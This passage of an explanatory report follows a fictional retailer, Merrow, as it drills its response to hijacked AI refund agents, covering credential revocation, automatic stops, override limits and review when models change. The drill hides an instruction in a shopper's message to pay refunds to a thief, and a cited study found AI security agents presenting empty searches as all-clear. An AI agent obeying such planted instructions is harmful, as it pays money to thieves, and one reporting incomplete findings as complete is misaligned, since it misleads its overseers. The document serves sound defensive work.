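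The last row of the report is easy to leave out. The security agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. The engineer may likewise relax if she reads "no suspicious messages found", but if she also reads that the search only covered messages from midnight onward, she can ask about the evening.

The report does not recommend an action, because people seem to check less carefully when a machine tells them what to do. This could delay the response when the right action is obvious. Merrow accepts the delay because its software has already taken the most urgent steps. Merrow also uses one developer's model for the refund agents and another's for the investigation, so that the two models are less likely to share faults.

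### A drill that finds a fault

SC Media recommends that some exercises begin after a safeguard has failed. Merrow builds a copy of its refund system that uses imaginary money. Merrow tells the engineers that a drill will take place some night this month. On a Sunday, the organisers send the copy a shopper's message with a hidden instruction to pay refunds into a thief's accounts.

The refunds start at 2:00. At 2:04 they meet the trigger, and the AI revokes the agent's credential and pages the duty engineer. She acknowledges the page at 2:06, sees "credential revoked" and begins to read the report. She assumes the refunds have stopped and she is now looking for the cause. Refunds are still going out when the organisers end the drill at 3:10.

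The joint guidance describes this kind of technical fault. The payment service had checked the agent's permission only when the agent started up, so revoking the credential had no effect. Merrow changes the service to check before every refund.

The drill also exposed a fault in the table. The software was supposed to stop the agent if nobody answered within 30 minutes, but it counted the engineer's acknowledgement as an answer and cancelled the countdown, although she had confirmed only that she was awake. A run at OpenAI in September likewise continued after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. Merrow's drill lasted 66 minutes after the trigger, which would have cost $220,000 with real money.

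Merrow revises two rows. The countdown for stopping an agent now ends only when an engineer chooses "stop" or "continue" and gives a reason. Two minutes after a credential is revoked, the software now checks whether the agent is still making refunds and, if so, stops it without asking anyone. An agent that is still paying out money after losing its permission is almost certainly a real problem, so the case for an immediate stop is strong. Under the new rules, the agent in the drill would have stopped at 2:06, after causing about $7,000 of harm since the trigger. Merrow also adds a row to the AI's report that lists what the AI has done and whether it worked.

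The company then repeats the drill and finds a fault in the correction. The revocation works, but payments the bank had already queued keep appearing until 2:08. The software counts them as new refunds and stops an agent that is already under control, which would have cost $40,000. Merrow changes the check to count the refunds the agent requests instead of those the bank completes.

### Whether exercises improve real responses

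Merrow's drills found three faults that nobody had noticed. That is a good reason to hold drills, but it doesn't show that the engineers will do better in a real emergency. Nelson and colleagues give exercises a high priority, but write only that exercises "may" produce useful information and prepare staff. European nuclear regulators go further and want operators to practise early actions regularly in a full simulator, though this reflects the regulators' judgement rather than a measured benefit.

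The Überlingen collision provides some evidence from a real emergency. The 757's crew had practised with TCAS in a simulator and followed it at once. The Tupolev's crew hadn't practised with it in a simulator and didn't follow it. But the controller had already given the Tupolev an order, so the difference in training can't explain everything.

Merrow can collect better evidence of its own by recording, in drills and real incidents, how long it takes from trigger to stop and how often the decision is right. If the time falls from 66 minutes to five over several drills, the engineers may just have learned to expect stolen refunds. The organisers should vary the fault and sometimes use a false alarm, for which the right decision is to let the agent run. With two or three real incidents a year, Merrow may need several years to find out whether practice helps.

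### Expiry dates and new models

The table expires after six months unless the chief executive signs it again. An expiry date can be dangerous, because an engineer might find at 2 a.m. that her authority to stop an agent ended the day before. Merrow therefore lets only permissions expire. If nobody renews the table, the AI loses its access to logs and the company can't start new agents, but the engineers keep their authority to stop existing ones, and the automatic stops keep working.

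Nelson and colleagues recommend reviewing plans periodically and whenever an organisation finds that they need significant improvement. For AI agents, a new model should also prompt a review. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends evaluating agents as their models, tools and access change. Merrow's estimate that 10% of refund alarms are real is based on the old model's behaviour. A new model might set off more false alarms or find a way to steal that the trigger doesn't cover. Merrow therefore repeats the refund drill before it introduces a new model. For the first month afterwards, the software stops the agent after 15 minutes without a decision, rather than the usual 30.

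A change in an agent's access is easier to miss than a new model. If someone lets the refund agent change shoppers' addresses as well, the harm per hour may rise without anyone thinking of the emergency plan. The *Agentic AI addendum* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency includes such changes in authorisation among the things to monitor. Merrow's software won't grant an agent new access until the security lead has confirmed or changed the agent's row in the table.

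### Departing from the rules

The table will not cover every emergency. Suppose the refund agent is also the only system that can cancel deliveries of a dangerous product, and an automatic stop would let 500 faulty heaters go out in the morning. The incident commander may depart from most of the rules, for example by warning shoppers without waiting for the head of customer service. But she cannot restart the agent alone or cancel an automatic stop while its trigger persists. She can have the warehouse staff hold the heaters, or call the two people who can approve a restart once the trigger has cleared.

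Keeping the agent off may still sometimes do more harm than letting it run. Merrow therefore lets the security lead and the head of operations jointly override an automatic stop for up to one hour at a time. This weakens the rule it took from nuclear plants, but a reactor's designers understand their safety systems far better than Merrow understands its agents. Because of the one-hour limit, the agent stops again if the security lead and the head of operations get distracted or can't agree to continue.

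Anyone who orders a departure by telephone has to prove who they are. Software can now imitate a chief executive's voice well enough that recognising it proves little. The engineer therefore calls back on a number from a printed list, not one the caller gives her.

Nelson and colleagues include recording and tracking exceptions in risk management. At Merrow, anyone who departs from a rule records the rule, her reason, what she expects to happen and when the departure will end. She does this beforehand if she can, and otherwise within an hour. The next working day, somebody who took no part in the incident reviews the entry, using only what she could have known at the time. If the engineers have departed from the same rule three times for the same reason, the security lead must either change the rule or explain in writing why it should stay.
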